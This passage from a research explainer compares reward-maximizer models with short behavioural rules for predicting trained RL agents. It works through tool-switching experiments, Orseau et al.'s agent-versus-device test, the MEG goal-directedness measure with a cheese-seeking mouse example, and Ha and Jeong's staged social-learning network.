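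Suppose 5% of chests have changed, q is 1%, and the budget is 102,400 attempts. With groups of 4, the model encounters 1,280 changed chests and has a 3.9% chance of a successful group each time, which gives about 50 successful groups. With groups of 256, the chance rises to 92%, but the model encounters only 20 changed chests, which gives about 18 successful groups.

In the experiments, a model had a 50% chance of learning to switch with about 35 expected successes, a 10% chance with 10 and a 90% chance with 80. More training could help models learn a rare switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 models learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, almost exactly the result predicted from the number of expected successes.

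The models mostly learned to switch tools either for all nine tested pairs of obstacles and tools or for none. In one run, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points on a pair for which the model had never tried the other tool during reward training. The model had apparently learned a general rule to try the other tool after the usual one fails.

The same reward thus produced two kinds of agent, and the reward alone is not enough to tell which kind an agent is. A maximizer model predicts the first kind fairly well, while "keep using the key" predicts the second kind better.

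### An agent or a device?

Two formal methods test how well a goal explains behavior. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of an object that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. If it is an "agent", it mostly takes a shortest path to one of the balloons. If it is a "device", it reacts only to its last move and to what is in the square ahead, such as a wall. With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

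P(agent) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the average probability of the observed moves over all the agents or devices considered.

Suppose the object has just moved right and moves right six more times along an open row. One balloon lies further along the row, and the other three are behind. For the balloon ahead, averaging over all error rates gives the moves a probability of 1/7, and each of the four balloons has a prior weight of 1/4. The other balloons add almost nothing, so M_agent is about .036. A device may favour any of the four directions when the square ahead is empty, and averaging over all the possible preferences gives

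M_device = 3! × 6! / 9! = .012

The probability that the object is an agent is therefore about 75%.

The result depends on which devices the comparison includes. A device with the fixed rule "keep going", and the same uncertainty about its error rate, would give the moves a probability of 1/7, or .143, and would be favored over the balloon-seeking agents by four to one. Orseau and colleagues spread the prior over a huge number of possible reactions, which puts a rule that someone could have written down beforehand at a disadvantage.

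In Orseau and colleagues' examples, the path of an object that went straight to a balloon was over 900 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The path of one that ran in circles was more than 100 million times as probable under the device description. A third object, which headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, looked like a device at first, but looked like an agent once they allowed agents to change goals.

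The experimenters steered the object themselves, so these examples test the method but do not show what training produces. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested only small grids and attempts experiments in more complex environments.

### A mouse that always turns right

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how much better a utility function predicts actions than random guessing does. For a single decision with n options, their measure is

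MEG = max over β of the average of [ln P_β(action) − ln(1/n)]

P_β has the same form as quantal response, with β as the precision. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row with cheese at one end, and the utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β makes P_β equal to .80, and

MEG = .80 ln .80 + .20 ln .20 + ln 2 = .19

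A mouse that always gets the cheese scores ln 2, or .69.

Now suppose the cheese was on the right throughout training. One mouse has learned to go to the cheese, and another has learned to go right. The table shows their scores in training and in two new settings.

| Where the cheese is | Goes to the cheese | Always goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the right (training) | .69 | .69 |
| On either side equally often | .69 | 0 |
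| Always on the left | .69 | .69 |

The second mouse scores .69 in the last row because the measure also counts reliably avoiding the cheese as goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version with a minus sign for such cases. But maximizing over β is also a problem because it refits the model to each new setting. With the β fitted in training, the utility function would predict the second mouse wrongly every time in the last row, while the rule "always go right" would predict every move in all three rows.

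MEG is therefore closer to a measure of fit than of out-of-sample prediction. It also compares the utility function only with random choice, so a high score doesn't mean the function predicts better than a short rule. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the setting can change the score, and suggest that goals that predict behavior across such changes may be the "true" ones.

They tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell as they made more of the moves random. It also fell when they added more goal squares, even though the policy was still optimal, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

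The choice of what to measure also matters, because any fixed policy maximizes some utility function if that function may depend on the actions themselves. The second mouse, for example, maximizes its number of right turns. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds further conceptual and technical problems with the definition and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if so, researchers can still compare how many new actions a stated goal and a stated rule each predict.

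### How far training has got

The maximizer model should predict an agent's choices well once the agent has trained thoroughly on a task that stays the same. Suppose the best action in every one-step decision earns at least .10 more than any other. If an agent earns .01 less than the maximum on average, it can miss the best action in at most 10% of decisions, because each miss loses at least .10. The maximizer model is then right at least 90% of the time, however the agent makes its choices. If the average loss is .05, the model is only guaranteed to be right half the time. When two actions tie for the highest reward, the maximizer model can't predict which one the agent will take, but a short rule may.

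During training, an agent may follow a rule that it later abandons. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2023) trained a neural network that controlled 100 simulated individuals searching for good solutions to a puzzle. Each individual could see the solutions and payoffs of three others, and the network's behavior changed as training progressed.

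| Rounds of training | What the network had learned to do |
|---|---|
| 0 | search at random |
| about 1,500 | copy the most common solution |
| about 2,500 | copy the best solution |
| after 3,000 | copy the best solution if it beats one's own, otherwise search at random |

The reward never changed, so a model based on the reward alone would make the same predictions at every stage. The last rule describes the finished network quite well but not completely. The network earned an average of 83.0, while individuals who followed a fixed rule of this kind earned 77.5. The difference must come from choices the rule does not capture.

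None of the studies described here, including those from 2025 and 2026, fitted both a short rule and a reward-maximizing model to a trained agent's actions and compared them on held-out actions. The soccer study comes closest, since it reports how well trees predict trained players, but it doesn't test a maximizer. Researchers could make this comparison in Fort Attack by predicting the built-in networks' actions with trees and, separately, by calculating which action gives the best chance of winning. They could then move the fort and score both models again without refitting them.
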